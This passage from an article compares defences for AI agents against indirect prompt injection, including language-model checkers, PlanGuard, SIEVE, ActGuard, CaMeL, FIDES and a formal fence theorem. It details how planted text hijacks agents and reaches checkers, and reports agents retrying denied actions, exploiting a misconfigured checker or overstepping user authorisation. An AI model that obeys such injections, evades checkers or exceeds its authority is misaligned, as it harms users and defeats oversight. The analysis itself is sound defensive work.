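In the coding tests, the probes removed about 70% of the successful attempts against the two Opus models but only 9% of those against Mythos 5. A checker's miss rate evidently depends on which attacks get past the policy model, and the few that worked on Mythos 5 may also have been harder for the probes to detect. The Mythos 5 figure is uncertain, however, because it reflects a drop from roughly 36 to 33 successes in 8,000 attempts, and repeated attempts at one scenario are not independent evidence.

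How much safety a checker adds also depends on how well the policy model resists attacks on its own. In coding, probes lowered the attack success rate by about 5 percentage points for Opus 4.8 and by less than half a point for Opus 5. Replacing Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 lowered the rate more than adding probes to Opus 4.8 did. In the browser, however, Opus 4.8 with auto mode was safer than Opus 5 without it. Mythos 5 had the lowest rate of the three models in coding without safeguards, but nearly a third of browser attacks on it succeeded, so judging it by coding alone could understate its need for a checker.

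In computer use, the probes cut successful attempts against Opus 4.8 by 28%, but the number of scenarios that Shade broke at least once rose from seven to eight. A difference of one scenario isn't meaningful by itself. Together, though, the results suggest that the probes would have reduced what an attacker gained from a single attempt, but not from 200 attempts at the same agent.

The same was partly true of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. VentureBeat reports from its system card, published in February 2026, that a single attack on a computer-use agent without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, an attacker succeeded at least once in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and in 57.1% with them. With that many attempts, an attacker who knows nothing about the safeguards can find text they miss by chance.

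The browser results are the most impressive, but they do not isolate the effect of one checker. Auto mode contains both the probes and the classifier, and Anthropic gives no browser result for the probes alone. Anthropic ran the browser tests in its Claude Cowork product, which always uses the probes, so no customer has the agent shown in the column without safeguards. A user who switches on auto mode gains only the protection that the full system adds beyond the probes. Even with no successes in 129 scenarios, the true success rate of similar attacks could still be about 2%.

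### Whether the attackers adapted to the safeguards

Anthropic says the attackers in these tests were adaptive and refined their attacks by interacting with the model, but it does not say that the safeguards were on while they did so. In the coding tests, Shade learned on earlier models and then used what it had learned against newer ones, so it was not fully adapted even to the newer models. In the computer-use tests, Shade optimised its attacks directly against the test cases. A real attacker would rarely have that advantage, but it is still different from optimising against the probes.

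The probes were exposed to the attacker's text, but as far as Anthropic reports, nobody had designed that text to get past them. An attacker who knew about the probes should succeed at least as often as in the column with safeguards on, but we can't tell from these tests how much more often.

The tables also contain no false alarm rates, so they do not show how much legitimate work the safeguards disrupted.

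An older comparison shows how much the quality of a safeguard matters. Anthropic tested Claude for Chrome, its browser extension, with an automated attacker that tries and combines techniques already known to work. With Claude Opus 4.5, the attacker succeeded in 8.0% of attempts against the model alone, 7.6% with an old set of safeguards and 1.4% with an improved set. Across the four models tested, the old safeguards reduced the number of successful attacks by 5% to 22%, and the improved ones reduced it by 80% to 86%. This attacker could adapt to the safeguards at most by choosing among known techniques. Developers can also build safeguards to recognise known techniques more easily than new ones, so part of the improvement might disappear against a new kind of attack.

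Changes in the safeguards also make cards hard to compare. VentureBeat reports that the May 2026 card for Opus 4.8 listed a browser attack success rate of 31.5% without safeguards and 0.5% with them. Two months later, the Opus 5 card repeated the 31.5% but listed 0.08% for Opus 4.8 with auto mode. On about 1,290 attempts, 0.5% is six successes and 0.08% is one.

### Benchmarks with fixed attacks

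Gray Swan has also built a benchmark of indirect prompt injections with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and several developers. It is closer to an independent measurement, but its attacks are fixed, so they can't adapt to a safeguard that a developer adds later. Participants in a public competition found the attacks, and the benchmark replays those that worked on many models.

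OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, with safeguards on, an attacker had an estimated 8.5% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts on this benchmark against Astra, the company's flagship model since September 2026. The figure for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 27.0%. The 8.5% measures the model and its safeguards together, so it doesn't show how much either contributed.

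Anthropic ran its own models on the benchmark without safeguards and reports 2.0% for Opus 5 within 15 attempts. This figure is not directly comparable with Astra's 8.5%, because Anthropic used a selection of 1,130 attacks and OpenAI used a different selection of 1,810. For the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic reports 20.0% and OpenAI reports 27.0%.

OpenAI and Anthropic both expect their newest models to resist injection better than the previous ones. OpenAI reports that Astra withstood 99.79% of indirect injections in its internal tests, up from 96.23%. The attacks came from GPT-Red, the company's automated attacker, whose approach is also used to generate attacks for training. The tests measured the model's own resistance, not that of an added checker. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better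 on every prompt injection test, but was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. If policy models keep improving, a checker will prevent fewer successful attacks in tests like these. It could still matter a great deal where the model turns out to be weak, as Mythos 5 was in the browser.

### Asking the user, and continuing after a denial

OpenAI also tested a safeguard in which the user acts as the checker. Its agents worked in simulated office applications, where ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions made mistakes easy. OpenAI then added a confirmation policy, an instruction about when the model should stop and ask the user for approval. The share of tasks with an unintended outcome, such as a leaked document or an unauthorised purchase, fell from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, which started at 3.4%, it fell only to 3.0%.

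Unauthorised transactions fell the most, from 38.0% to 7.4% for Sol. But the policy model decides when to ask the user for confirmation, so a hijacked model could skip that step, or describe a fraudulent order so that the user approves it. The test also measured how agents handle difficult office work, not how they respond to an attacker who knows about the policy. The result is therefore good evidence that confirmation prevents mistakes, but much weaker evidence that it prevents attacks.

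OpenAI also tested how agents respond to a rejection, by starting them just after Auto-review, the checker for its coding agent, had denied an action. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the denial in 5% of runs, nearly always by repeating a similar command, and in 0.3% it exploited a gap in a badly configured checker. Astra did neither in any run. So newer models may be less likely to make a second harmful attempt on their own initiative after a rejection. But OpenAI describes no attacker in these runs, whereas the retries that made Wu and colleagues' agent less safe came from a policy model that was still reading a false caption.

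## Keeping the checker out of the attacker's reach

Wu and colleagues could give their evaluator a clean caption. The designer of a deployed agent has to decide what the checker may read, which is difficult because text that could mislead the checker often contains facts it needs.

### How the attacker's text gets to a checker

The seller can reach the checker most directly through raw content, such as a sentence in her listing addressed to it. A checker that never reads the listing still has to read the proposed action, and the action's arguments can contain text. An order for one unit of item 4471 gives the seller almost no way to address the checker, but a hijacked policy model can copy her words into a free-text delivery note or an email that the agent proposes to send.

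Many agents write a line of reasoning before each action, and some checkers read it. If the policy model accepts a seller's false claim, for example that the user now wants a grey rucksack, its reasoning will state that claim as fact. The claim can then be more persuasive to the checker than it was in the listing, because it now comes from the user's own agent.

Shared memory is easier to overlook. Several components read the same notes, files and conversation history, so planted text can reach the checker many steps after the agent first met it. The text may also lose the label showing where it came from. Anthropic describes this problem in coding agents that delegate tasks to other agents, called subagents. A subagent receives the main agent's instruction in place of a user message, so a checker there would treat the task as the user's request. Anthropic therefore runs its classifier when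 the main agent delegates the task, while the user's real request is still available for comparison. The classifier runs again when the results come back, but it can then only attach a warning.

Even with all these routes closed, the checker is not independent of the policy model if both use the same underlying language model. Suppose that language model wrongly treats a refundable deposit as free to the user. The policy model may propose an order with a large deposit, and the checker may approve it for the same reason. An attacker who finds this mistake by testing the language model can exploit it without sending any text to the checker.

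### PlanGuard's isolated planner

Gong and Deng (2026), in *PlanGuard*, describe a defence that settles what the agent should do before it reads anything from outside. It works in four steps:

1. An isolated planner, itself a language model, receives only the user's request and the definitions of the available tools. It writes a reference set of actions, each with a tool name and arguments.
2. When the agent proposes an action, ordinary code compares it with the reference set and allows an exact match.
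3. If no action in the set uses the proposed tool, the code blocks the proposal.
4. If the tool is in the set but the arguments differ, a second language model, the intent verifier, judges whether the difference is harmless.

The intent verifier is needed because language models write the same value inconsistently. The planner may write "last_week" where the agent writes "lastweek". When Gong and Deng blocked every mismatch, the false alarm rate was 27% on one part of their benchmark and 38% on the other. The intent verifier reduced these rates to about 1% and 3%, or 1.49% overall.

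Gong and Deng tested the defence on InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases with planted instructions. They told the agent to obey any command it found in a tool's output, so that the model's own resistance to such commands would not hide the effect of the defence. With the defence, the attack success rate fell from 72.8% to zero. They do not report how many of the user's tasks the agent completed.

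That zero is better evidence for the code than for the intent verifier, because the attack success rate was zero even without the intent verifier. InjecAgent lists its 62 attacker tools separately from its 17 user tools, so a typical attack makes the agent call a tool the request doesn't need, such as one that unlocks a door. The code can block that call by the tool's name. The dishonest seller's attack uses the right tool, the one that places orders, but with the wrong item, so it would go to the intent verifier.

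The intent verifier reads the agent's stated reasoning along with the request, the reference set and the proposed action, which reopens a route that the isolated planner had closed. Gong and Deng consider it difficult for an attacker to hide a prompt for the verifier in the action's arguments, because the agent would have to copy an elaborate prompt exactly, and fields for dates, identifiers or currencies would reject the extra text. Their argument does not cover the agent's reasoning, which has no fixed format. The seller can reach the verifier there without an elaborate prompt if the policy model accepts her claims and repeats them. Gong and Deng did not test an adaptive attacker. Removing the reasoning from the verifier's input would close the route again, but might cause more false alarms.

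### Plans that follow values through the run

An isolated planner also cannot predict what the agent will find. If the user asks for the cheapest red backpack, the planner can predict that the agent will place an order but not which item number it will use, so every legitimate order would go to the intent verifier.

*SIEVE* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a plan that specifies where each value should come from. A language model writes this plan, called an intent graph, from the request and descriptions of the tools and their outputs. The graph lists the expected tool calls and their order. It ties each argument to a fixed value in the request, a named field in an earlier tool's result, or an entire earlier result when the model cannot tell which part will matter.

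Code allows a call if it matches exactly one expected step and every argument equals the value the graph specifies. An argument tied to a whole result never passes this check, because the code has no single value to compare it with. The seller cannot use persuasive text to get a call past the check, but the check covers only where a value came from. It would not catch a false price that she entered in the price field, because the value still comes from the right field.

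Any call that fails the code's check goes to an adjudicator. This is a language model that can read the request, evidence from the run so far, the proposed call and the agent's justification, and by default it is the same model as the agent. Its rating enters a score in which every term lies between 0 and 1:

score = 0.7 × adjudicator's rating + 0.1 × similarity between request and justification + 0.1 × reliability of the source + 0.1 × (1 − risk of the tool)

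SIEVE allows the call if the score is at least 0.8, blocks it at 0.5 or below, and asks the user in between. The adjudicator comes close to deciding alone, since a rating of 0 limits the score to 0.3, which blocks the call, and a rating of 1 guarantees at least 0.7, which prevents a block. In tasks without an attack, the adjudicator handled 2.05 actions per task, compared with 3.60 in a version that sent it every monitored action, so more than half of the monitored actions still depended on a component that the attacker's text can reach.

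Liang and colleagues tested SIEVE on AgentLure, whose attacks are disguised as legitimate task information, and on AgentDojo, an older benchmark of planted instructions. On AgentLure, SIEVE reduced the attack success rate from 33.1% to 5.94%, while task completion without an attack fell only from 100% to 97.5%. IPIGuard, a competing defence that holds the agent to a graph made in advance, reduced the attack success rate further, to 2.81%, but completed only 42.5% of the unattacked tasks. This difference in task completion is the main argument for letting a language model approve departures from the plan.

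In a further test, another model, Kimi K2.6, rewrote each attack once with access to SIEVE's scoring rules and a record of how each attack had fared. The number of successful attacks rose from 19 to 24 out of 320, or 7.5%. The small rise is encouraging, but the model had only one try and could change only the wording, whereas real attackers can keep revising.

### A verifier that reads everything

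*ActGuard* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) takes nearly the opposite approach to PlanGuard. Its verifier reads the whole history of tool results, marked as untrusted data, and searches it for the planted instruction.

At each step, the agent predicts one to three tools it may need next. If it then chooses a different tool, ActGuard retrieves the passages most relevant to the action, masks them one at a time, and measures how much masking each one weakens the preference for the chosen tool over an expected one. If the tool was expected, ActGuard instead looks for passages that match the action's arguments, such as an address or a recipient. The verifier reads the request, the action, the history and the selected passages. ActGuard masks any passage the verifier judges malicious, and the agent proposes a new action, which goes through the same audit.

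The search by arguments matters most. Without it, the attack success rate on one part of the benchmark rose from 3.0% to 24.5%. Checking only whether an agent uses an expected tool misses much of the harm.

Wang and colleagues tried two adaptive attacks. They repeated the planted text many times to crowd other passages out of the limited selection, and they added a sentence telling any safety auditor to declare the text harmless. Neither raised the attack success rate, which was 1.55% with the added sentence, compared with 2.14% before. The verifier can therefore withstand a blunt order to ignore its rules, but nobody searched for more effective wording.

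The benefit also depended on the agent. With GPT-4o-mini, ActGuard made attacks much rarer and slightly improved task completion. With the newer DeepSeek-V4-Flash, only 5.36% of attacks worked without a defence. ActGuard cut this to zero, but completion of unattacked tasks fell from 70% to 60%.

### Claims checked against the server's own facts

Stated reasons are dangerous when a good story can win approval. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents*, remove that reward. The agent must attach a form to each action that states the tool, the resource, any limits on amounts, the destination, the risk and any untrusted sources. The server compares these claims with its own records of what the user requested, what the tool does and what the policy allows. For an amount of money, the rule is

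amount in the call ≤ amount claimed ≤ amount that the request permits

A contradiction leads to a denial, and missing or uncertain information leads to human review. If everything matches, the action still needs its usual permissions, because the strictest verdict always applies. A hijacked policy model can fill in the form dishonestly, but this cannot give it more authority than it already had.

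The evidence for this design is thinner than for the others. Zhu and Wang wrote 136 scenarios, and the full check allowed none of the 96 that contained a serious contradiction. A version that accepted any written justification allowed 62.5% of them. But the expected answers came from the same rules that the program implements, so the test shows that the program follows its rules without testing whether those rules stop attackers. Zhu and Wang also adapted 23 proposed actions from AgentDojo, 12 of them attacks. Simpler controls already held all 12 attacks for review, and the full check denied them instead.

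The server also needs the right facts. For a request to buy the cheapest red backpack, some trusted component would have to turn "cheapest" into a price limit, which requires looking at the listings.

The table compares the test results. Task completion is for runs without an attack.

| Design | Benchmark and agent | Attack success, before and after | Task completion, before and after | Adaptive test |
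|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanGuard, Gong and Deng | InjecAgent, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 72.8%, 0% | Not reported | None |
| SIEVE, Liang and colleagues | AgentLure, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.1%, 5.94% | 100%, 97.5% | 7.5% after one rewrite |
| | AgentDojo, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 11.99%, 0.34% | 89.7%, 87.6% | None |
| ActGuard, Wang and colleagues | AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini | 51.07%, 2.14% | 46.7%, 48.3% | No rise in two tests |
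| | AgentDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 33.93%, 0.42% | 67.0%, 68.0% | None |
| Explanation-bound execution, Zhu and Wang | 23 actions adapted from AgentDojo | Not measured | Not measured | None |

The rows can't be ranked because the agents and attacks differ. Even the two AgentDojo results are hard to compare. SIEVE's 11.99% is the attack success rate on an undefended agent, averaged over four wordings of the attack, three of which worked less than 3% of the time. With the fourth, SIEVE reduced the success rate from 41.31% to 0.84%.

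### The checkers in Chrome and Claude Code

Google's Chrome browser can use its Gemini model to carry out tasks on websites. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes the User Alignment Critic, a separate Gemini-based model that approves or rejects each proposed action. The critic receives metadata about the action but no unfiltered web content. Parker accepts that the critic has "less context" but argues that its job is also simpler.

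He claims only that a web page cannot poison the critic directly. A hijacked planner still chooses the action that the metadata describes, so a page can still influence the critic indirectly through the action's arguments. Chrome narrows this route in one place with a fixed rule that restricts web addresses written by the model to known public ones, because an invented address could leak private data.

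After a rejection, the critic sends feedback to the planner, which can try again. Wu and colleagues' agent became less safe with a similar arrangement, but their evaluator had read the false caption. A critic that has never read the page is much less likely to pass on the attacker's instructions. Chrome also tries to get the user's approval before a purchase or payment. Parker gives no error rates for the critic.

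Anthropic says the classifier in Claude Code, its coding agent, reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose so that the agent cannot argue for a bad action, and removes tool results because planted instructions usually arrive there. If a file tells the agent to send the project's passwords to an outside address, the classifier never reads the file, but it can still recognise that the user did not ask for the passwords to be sent.

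Withholding the agent's messages and the tool results deprives the classifier of some useful evidence. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent found the name in a query or made it up. When Anthropic included this material, however, the classifier did worse at judging overeager actions, in which the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. Anthropic suspects that a shorter record is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's own framing. Without the user's messages, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that the user had plainly requested.

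The classifier first runs a quick filter that leans towards blocking, then a slower stage that reasons about whatever the filter flags. Together, the two stages had a false alarm rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls. They missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data and 17% of 52 real overeager actions. With so few real cases, the true miss rate for overeager actions could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but interpreted the user's words too broadly, for example by treating "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite a project's history.

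Newer figures suggest an improvement, though they come from different tests. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in a study with 1,053 paid testers. Each tester saw one such command among ordinary permission requests, and together they stopped 13.6%. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than real users would. Still, the result is a concern for designs like SIEVE and Chrome's, which pass difficult cases to the user.

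Apollo Research, an AI safety company, then inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public and which changes the user has not yet committed, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. This context comes from the system rather than from the pages and files the agent reads, so adding it does not reopen the main route for injection. Some risk remains because the list of changed files contains file names, and an attacker may have chosen one of them.

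In a separate evaluation by the testing company Trajectory Labs, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against any of three recent Claude models with auto mode on. This is weak evidence for the checker, because only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models without safeguards, which left the checker almost nothing to catch. The attacks had also been developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. The same test is more informative about OpenAI's Auto-review, which reduced the attack success rate for GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%.

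### When only the withheld text reveals the harm

Gong and Deng give "Pay the bill in the email" as an example of a request that their planner cannot fully check. Suppose a plumber emails the user a bill for 240 dollars, payable to an account ending in 11. An attacker who can write in the same thread adds that the account has changed to one ending in 99. The policy model accepts the change and proposes to pay 240 dollars to the account ending in 99.

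A checker that reads only the request and the action finds a payment where the user asked for a payment. Had the plumber's real account ended in 99, the action would have looked exactly the same. The checker must therefore stop honest and fraudulent payments at the same rate, which means that

miss rate = 1 − false alarm rate

If the checker stops 5% of honest payments, it misses 95% of fraudulent ones. A more capable model would not help, because the input lacks the information needed to tell honest payments from fraudulent ones.

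A checker that reads the thread can detect the two account numbers. Suppose it misses 20% of such frauds at first, and 80% once the attacker adds a line claiming that the bank has verified the change. Even then it does better on this payment than the checker that cannot read the thread. But the user will also make requests that involve no payment, such as asking only for a summary of the email. Any payment is then suspicious, and a checker that never reads the thread should stop nearly all of them, while the attacker may be able to get one past the checker that does read it.

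A designer can use both checkers and allow an action only if both approve it. The checker that reads the email can then only block actions, so an attacker who takes it over still has to get her payment past the isolated checker.

PlanGuard and SIEVE let the more exposed component overrule the other. PlanGuard's intent verifier can approve arguments that do not match the plan, and SIEVE's adjudicator can approve any departure from the graph. This keeps false alarms low, but an attacker who misleads that component can get such deviations approved. In Claude Code, the slower stage can also overrule the quick filter, but both read the same input, so this gives an attacker no new way in.

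Reading the email helps only if the checker looks for the right thing. ActGuard's verifier looks for planted instructions, and its prompt gives a bill's payment details as an example of harmless text, so it might well accept the changed account number as an ordinary fact. A list of accounts that the user has paid before would be more useful, and even the isolated checker could consult it safely, but it would have no entry for a new plumber.

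The attacker might also replace the whole email, leaving no genuine account number for comparison. Liang and colleagues found this pattern in all 19 attacks that succeeded against SIEVE in the standard AgentLure test. In one, the user asked the agent to follow the action item in a calendar event, and the attacker had replaced the event's description with an instruction to share a budget file with an outsider. The adjudicator could read the description but could not tell that it was false. To catch a forged bill, the checker would need evidence from outside the email, such as an account number the plumber gave the user in person.

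## What a trusted monitor can guarantee when the model obeys the attacker

A runtime monitor made of ordinary code applies a fixed rule to each tool call and never interprets the attacker's text, so she cannot try to persuade it as she could a language-model checker, even one that reads very little. A designer can therefore assume that the model obeys every planted instruction and still prove that certain harms cannot happen. Microsoft's *information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* recommends much the same assumption, that an attacker with a prompt injection can achieve anything the agent could do for its user. It is hard to write a rule that stops the attacker and still lets the agent do its job.

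### Anderson's three requirements

The idea of a trusted monitor dates back to at least 1972, when the computer security consultant James Anderson described a reference monitor in a study for the US Air Force. A reference monitor checks every attempt by a program to use a protected resource. The system must always invoke it, attackers must be unable to tamper with it, and it must be small enough for people to verify.

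Suppose the user gives the shopping agent a limit of 60 dollars, and a monitor denies any order above it. The grey rucksack costs 90 dollars, so the monitor should deny an order for it however the listing is worded.

This protection fails if the agent can take some actions without the monitor checking them. For example, the monitor may check calls to the order tool while the agent also controls a browser in which the user is logged in to the shop. A hijacked policy model can then bypass the monitor by clicking the shop's purchase button.

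The guarantee also fails if the agent can tamper with the monitor. If the spending limit is in a settings file that the agent can edit, the hijacked model can raise it to 500 dollars before ordering. *Cascade* (Banerjee, Sahu et al., 2026) points out that faults in the software or hardware beneath a monitor can also expose it to tampering.

The third requirement is easy to neglect because a monitor can fail to meet it without anything visibly going wrong. A monitor that handles vouchers, bundles and foreign currencies may run to thousands of lines of code, and one of them may compare a price in pounds directly with a limit in dollars. A seller who finds this mistake can charge 55 pounds for the rucksack. A language-model checker does not meet the requirement, because nobody can yet determine from its weights what it will approve.

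Even a monitor that meets all three requirements enforces only its own rule. If the seller cuts the rucksack's price to 50 dollars, the monitor allows the order because it is within the limit, even though the user asked for a red backpack. Two recent designs, CaMeL and FIDES, use more informative rules that depend on where the data behind a call came from.

### CaMeL: trusted code runs the plan

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, settles the agent's steps before it reads anything from outside. PlanGuard's isolated planner does this too, but there a separate agent still proposes the actions. In CaMeL, trusted code carries out the plan itself:

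1. A planner, which is a language model, reads the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and makes its tool calls.
3. When the program needs to make sense of untrusted text, it passes the text to a second, quarantined language model. This model has no tools, and its answers must fit a fixed format.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its origin and with limits on who may receive it. A value computed from others inherits their tags.
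5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the tags with a security policy.

For the red backpack, the program might collect the listings, use the quarantined model to pick out those that describe a red backpack, drop any rated below four stars and order the cheapest. The seller's text cannot add a step, because the only model that reads it has no tools. But the text can still cause that model to classify the grey rucksack as red.

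The guarantee relies on the planner, the tools and the interpreter. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticises the interpreter's language, Python, because its flexible types and error handling make it hard to analyse in advance where information will flow. The paper recommends a simpler language designed for security. In Anderson's terms, the present interpreter is harder to verify than it needs to be.

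A fixed program also limits what the agent can do. The agent cannot handle a request such as "do the tasks on my to-do list", because the planner would have to write the steps before reading the list. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with FIDES, whose planner may read a result and then continue planning, though this has a drawback.

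### FIDES: labels that travel with the data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, which gives every piece of data two labels, one recording whether the data is trusted and the other listing who may read it. Anything derived from several pieces of data is subject to the restrictions on all of them. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document, and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both. The summary is untrusted if either document is.

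When a tool returns an untrusted email to a planner that has so far seen only trusted data, FIDES stores the email in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without reading the email, or ask a quarantined model to extract something from it. The planner can also open the email, but FIDES then treats all of its later decisions as untrusted.

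Before each tool call, ordinary code checks the labels. A consequential action, such as a payment, goes ahead only if the planner chose it in a trusted context. A call that sends data goes ahead under the same condition, or if every recipient is allowed to read the data. The planner therefore does not need to resist injection, because either it has not read the attacker's text or the code blocks its consequential calls.

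FIDES can relax this for answers too short to contain an instruction. If the quarantined model may answer only yes or no to "does this email ask for a meeting?", a policy can let the planner act on the answer. The attacker can still make the answer wrong, but cannot use it to give the planner instructions. Microsoft (2026) has since added FIDES as an experimental feature to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents.

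### Security and task completion

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. They counted 152 successful attacks against an undefended agent. Hiding untrusted text in variables reduced this to 21. These attacks still succeeded because the planner sometimes opened a variable and followed the instructions inside. With the label check switched on, no attack succeeded.

This zero is more informative than a zero from a language-model checker, because it follows from the rule rather than from weak attacks. But it depends on what counts as an attack, and AgentDojo's automatic scoring still recorded three successes. When Costa and colleagues inspected such cases across their agents, they found that AgentDojo had counted some blocked calls as successes, and that other attacks, such as posting a message without a link, broke no policy. Their policies also didn't require a call's arguments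 to be trusted, so an attacker could still corrupt the text of a message the user had asked the agent to send.

Kolluri and colleagues report that designs such as CaMeL and FIDES reduce task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. They consider the usual comparison unfair because it lets the undefended agent take every consequential action without asking the user, when many real products would ask first. So they measured how many tasks each agent completed with no approvals, and how many with as many approvals as it needed. They also built Prudentia, a version of FIDES whose planner is given the labels and policies and can plan around them.

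| Model | Undefended agent | FIDES, no approvals | FIDES, with approvals | Prudentia, no approvals | Prudentia, with approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.2% | 50.3% | 56.3% | 42.5% | 61.4% |
| o3-mini | 62.5% | 50.1% | 64.3% | 59.1% | 69.8% |
| o4-mini | 70.1% | 53.2% | 75.7% | 59.4% | 73.2% |
| GPT-5 | 72.3% | 57.1% | 78.9% | 72.7% | 80.0% |

With GPT-5, Prudentia completed as many tasks without asking for approval as the undefended agent did. When it could ask, it needed about 7 approvals across all the tasks it completed, compared with about 41 for FIDES. GPT-4o used the extra machinery badly and completed fewer tasks on its own with Prudentia than with FIDES. Models newer than GPT-5 may lose even less, but these experiments do not include any. A banking task with GPT-4o cost about 1.5 cents with FIDES and 3.9 cents with Prudentia, compared with 0.4 cents for an agent with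 the label check but no variables.

The AgentDojo runs contained no attacks. Kolluri and colleagues assume that the label check stops injected actions and that a person rejects any sent for approval. The second assumption is optimistic, given how few dangerous commands the testers in Anthropic's study stopped. In a separate test on copies of GitLab and Reddit, planted text diverted undefended agents in 15% to 61% of runs, depending on the model and site, and never diverted Prudentia. In that test, the user only asked the agent to post a comment or upvote a post, so the planner never had to open the untrusted text.

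### Why noninterference is too strict

A proof of security needs a precise definition of "secure". The classical definition for secrets is noninterference, which requires that nothing an attacker observes depends on the secrets. If the agent runs twice with the same emails but different private data, the attacker must see the same thing both times.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) describes an assistant that answers meeting requests with the user's free times. The user wants it to do this, but the answers depend on her calendar, so the assistant violates noninterference even without an attack.

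Costa and colleagues chose a weaker property than noninterference for FIDES because noninterference would in effect forbid any publicly visible call after the agent had read a secret. Their property, explicit secrecy, stops the agent from copying a secret into a message but still lets the secret influence which calls it makes. Another approach is declassification, in which someone specifies what the agent may release. This takes work for every task, and the specification doesn't describe what an injection adds.

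An assistant can obey an injected instruction without causing a breach. If an attacker writes "send me the user's free times" and the assistant obeys, the attacker learns only what an ordinary meeting request would have revealed.

### A comparison with an agent that never obeys

Dongol compares the real agent with an imaginary reference agent. A planner fixes a plan from the user's request before either agent reads untrusted content, and a trusted interpreter carries out the plan. A runtime monitor allows or blocks each tool call and each read of untrusted content. The two agents have the same plan and monitor, and differ only in that the real agent's model may obey planted instructions, while the reference agent's model never does.

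An agent leaks a pair of secrets if the attacker can send some input for which she would observe different things depending on which secret is the real one. The agent has relative security if

every pair of secrets that it leaks is also a pair that the reference agent leaks

The reference agent may need a different email to leak the same pair as the real agent. In the calendar example, the real agent leaks the calendar by following the attacker's planted instruction, while the reference agent leaks it in response to a genuine meeting request. The real agent still passes because it leaked nothing that the reference agent couldn't also leak.

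Now suppose the agent also holds a password reset code from another task, and the planted text adds "include the reset code". The real agent fails because it sends the code, which the reference agent never does, whatever email it receives. The two cases differ only in whether the plan could ever have released the secret, so the pass in the first case covers only the instruction to send the calendar. A different instruction could still expose something else.

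The definition can be too permissive because the reference agent may use a different input for each pair. Suppose the plan answers one guess at a four-digit code with "right" or "wrong". For any two codes, some guess tells them apart, so the reference agent leaks every pair. An injection that sends the attacker the entire code would therefore pass, even though a wrong guess without the injection rules out only one of the 10,000 codes. Dongol also defines a stricter version, uniform relative security, which rejects this injection because the reference agent's input cannot depend on the secrets.

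### The summariser and the fence theorem

Suppose the user asks for a summary of an email, and the agent has already looked up her account number and can fetch web pages. The email tells it to fetch a page on the attacker's site with the account number in the address. If the model obeys, the attacker reads the number in the site's records. The plan never fetches anything, so the reference agent reveals nothing, and the summariser fails.

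A fence fixes this by having the monitor withdraw the fetching tool as soon as the agent reads the email. The model can still attempt the fetch, but the monitor denies it, so the attacker sees nothing. The user still gets her summary because it doesn't require a fetch.

Dongol's fence theorem generalises this to every plan, whatever text the model treats as an instruction, under these conditions:

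- At the first untrusted read, the monitor revokes every tool that a planted instruction could call.
- Nothing later gives those tools back. An agent that handles one email after another has to restore them, and it can do so safely only in a fresh session, after the model has lost everything it retained from the earlier emails. In a reported attack on ChatGPT, a planted instruction survived in the product's long-term memory and took effect in later conversations.
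- Each injection makes a single tool call and does not run a longer program.
- The model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance. Its calls may contain secrets, but when it obeys cannot depend on a secret or on the monitor's answers.
- The attacker sees the contents and order of the messages that reach her, but not their timing or the monitor's refusals. A version that covers timing also requires that the plan's own sequence of steps doesn't depend on secrets.
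- The run ends. For an agent that runs indefinitely, the model must not obey for ever, or the plan would never advance.

The monitor silently denies each injected call, so the reference agent can simply wait during that step. In every other step, the two agents do the same thing under the same monitor. The attacker therefore sees the same messages from both, which is enough to prove the uniform version too.

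Dongol used Isabelle/HOL, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, to check the theorem and verdicts on 25 small agents. An AI coding agent helped write the proofs, but Isabelle checked every one. Isabelle can't check whether a real product satisfies the theorem's conditions.

The timing of the fence matters. In another set of cases, the plan itself calls a lock that revokes the sending tool, and the agent reads an untrusted email and a secret.

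| When the plan locks | What an injected message could contain |
|---|---|
| Early, before the email | Nothing, because the monitor denies it |
| In the middle, after the email but before the secret | Private data already in the agent's memory |
| Late, after the email and the secret | The secret, and anything else in memory |

Only the early lock protects the user in every case. The middle position can fail even though the agent hasn't yet read the secret, because agents often keep data from earlier sessions and the model may obey the email immediately.

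A fence suits tasks that need no sensitive tool after the first untrusted read. The shopping agent's order tool is sensitive because a malicious seller would try to trigger it through the text of a listing. The monitor would therefore revoke the tool when the agent read its first listing, and the agent could never buy anything.

### Approving a tool or an exact call

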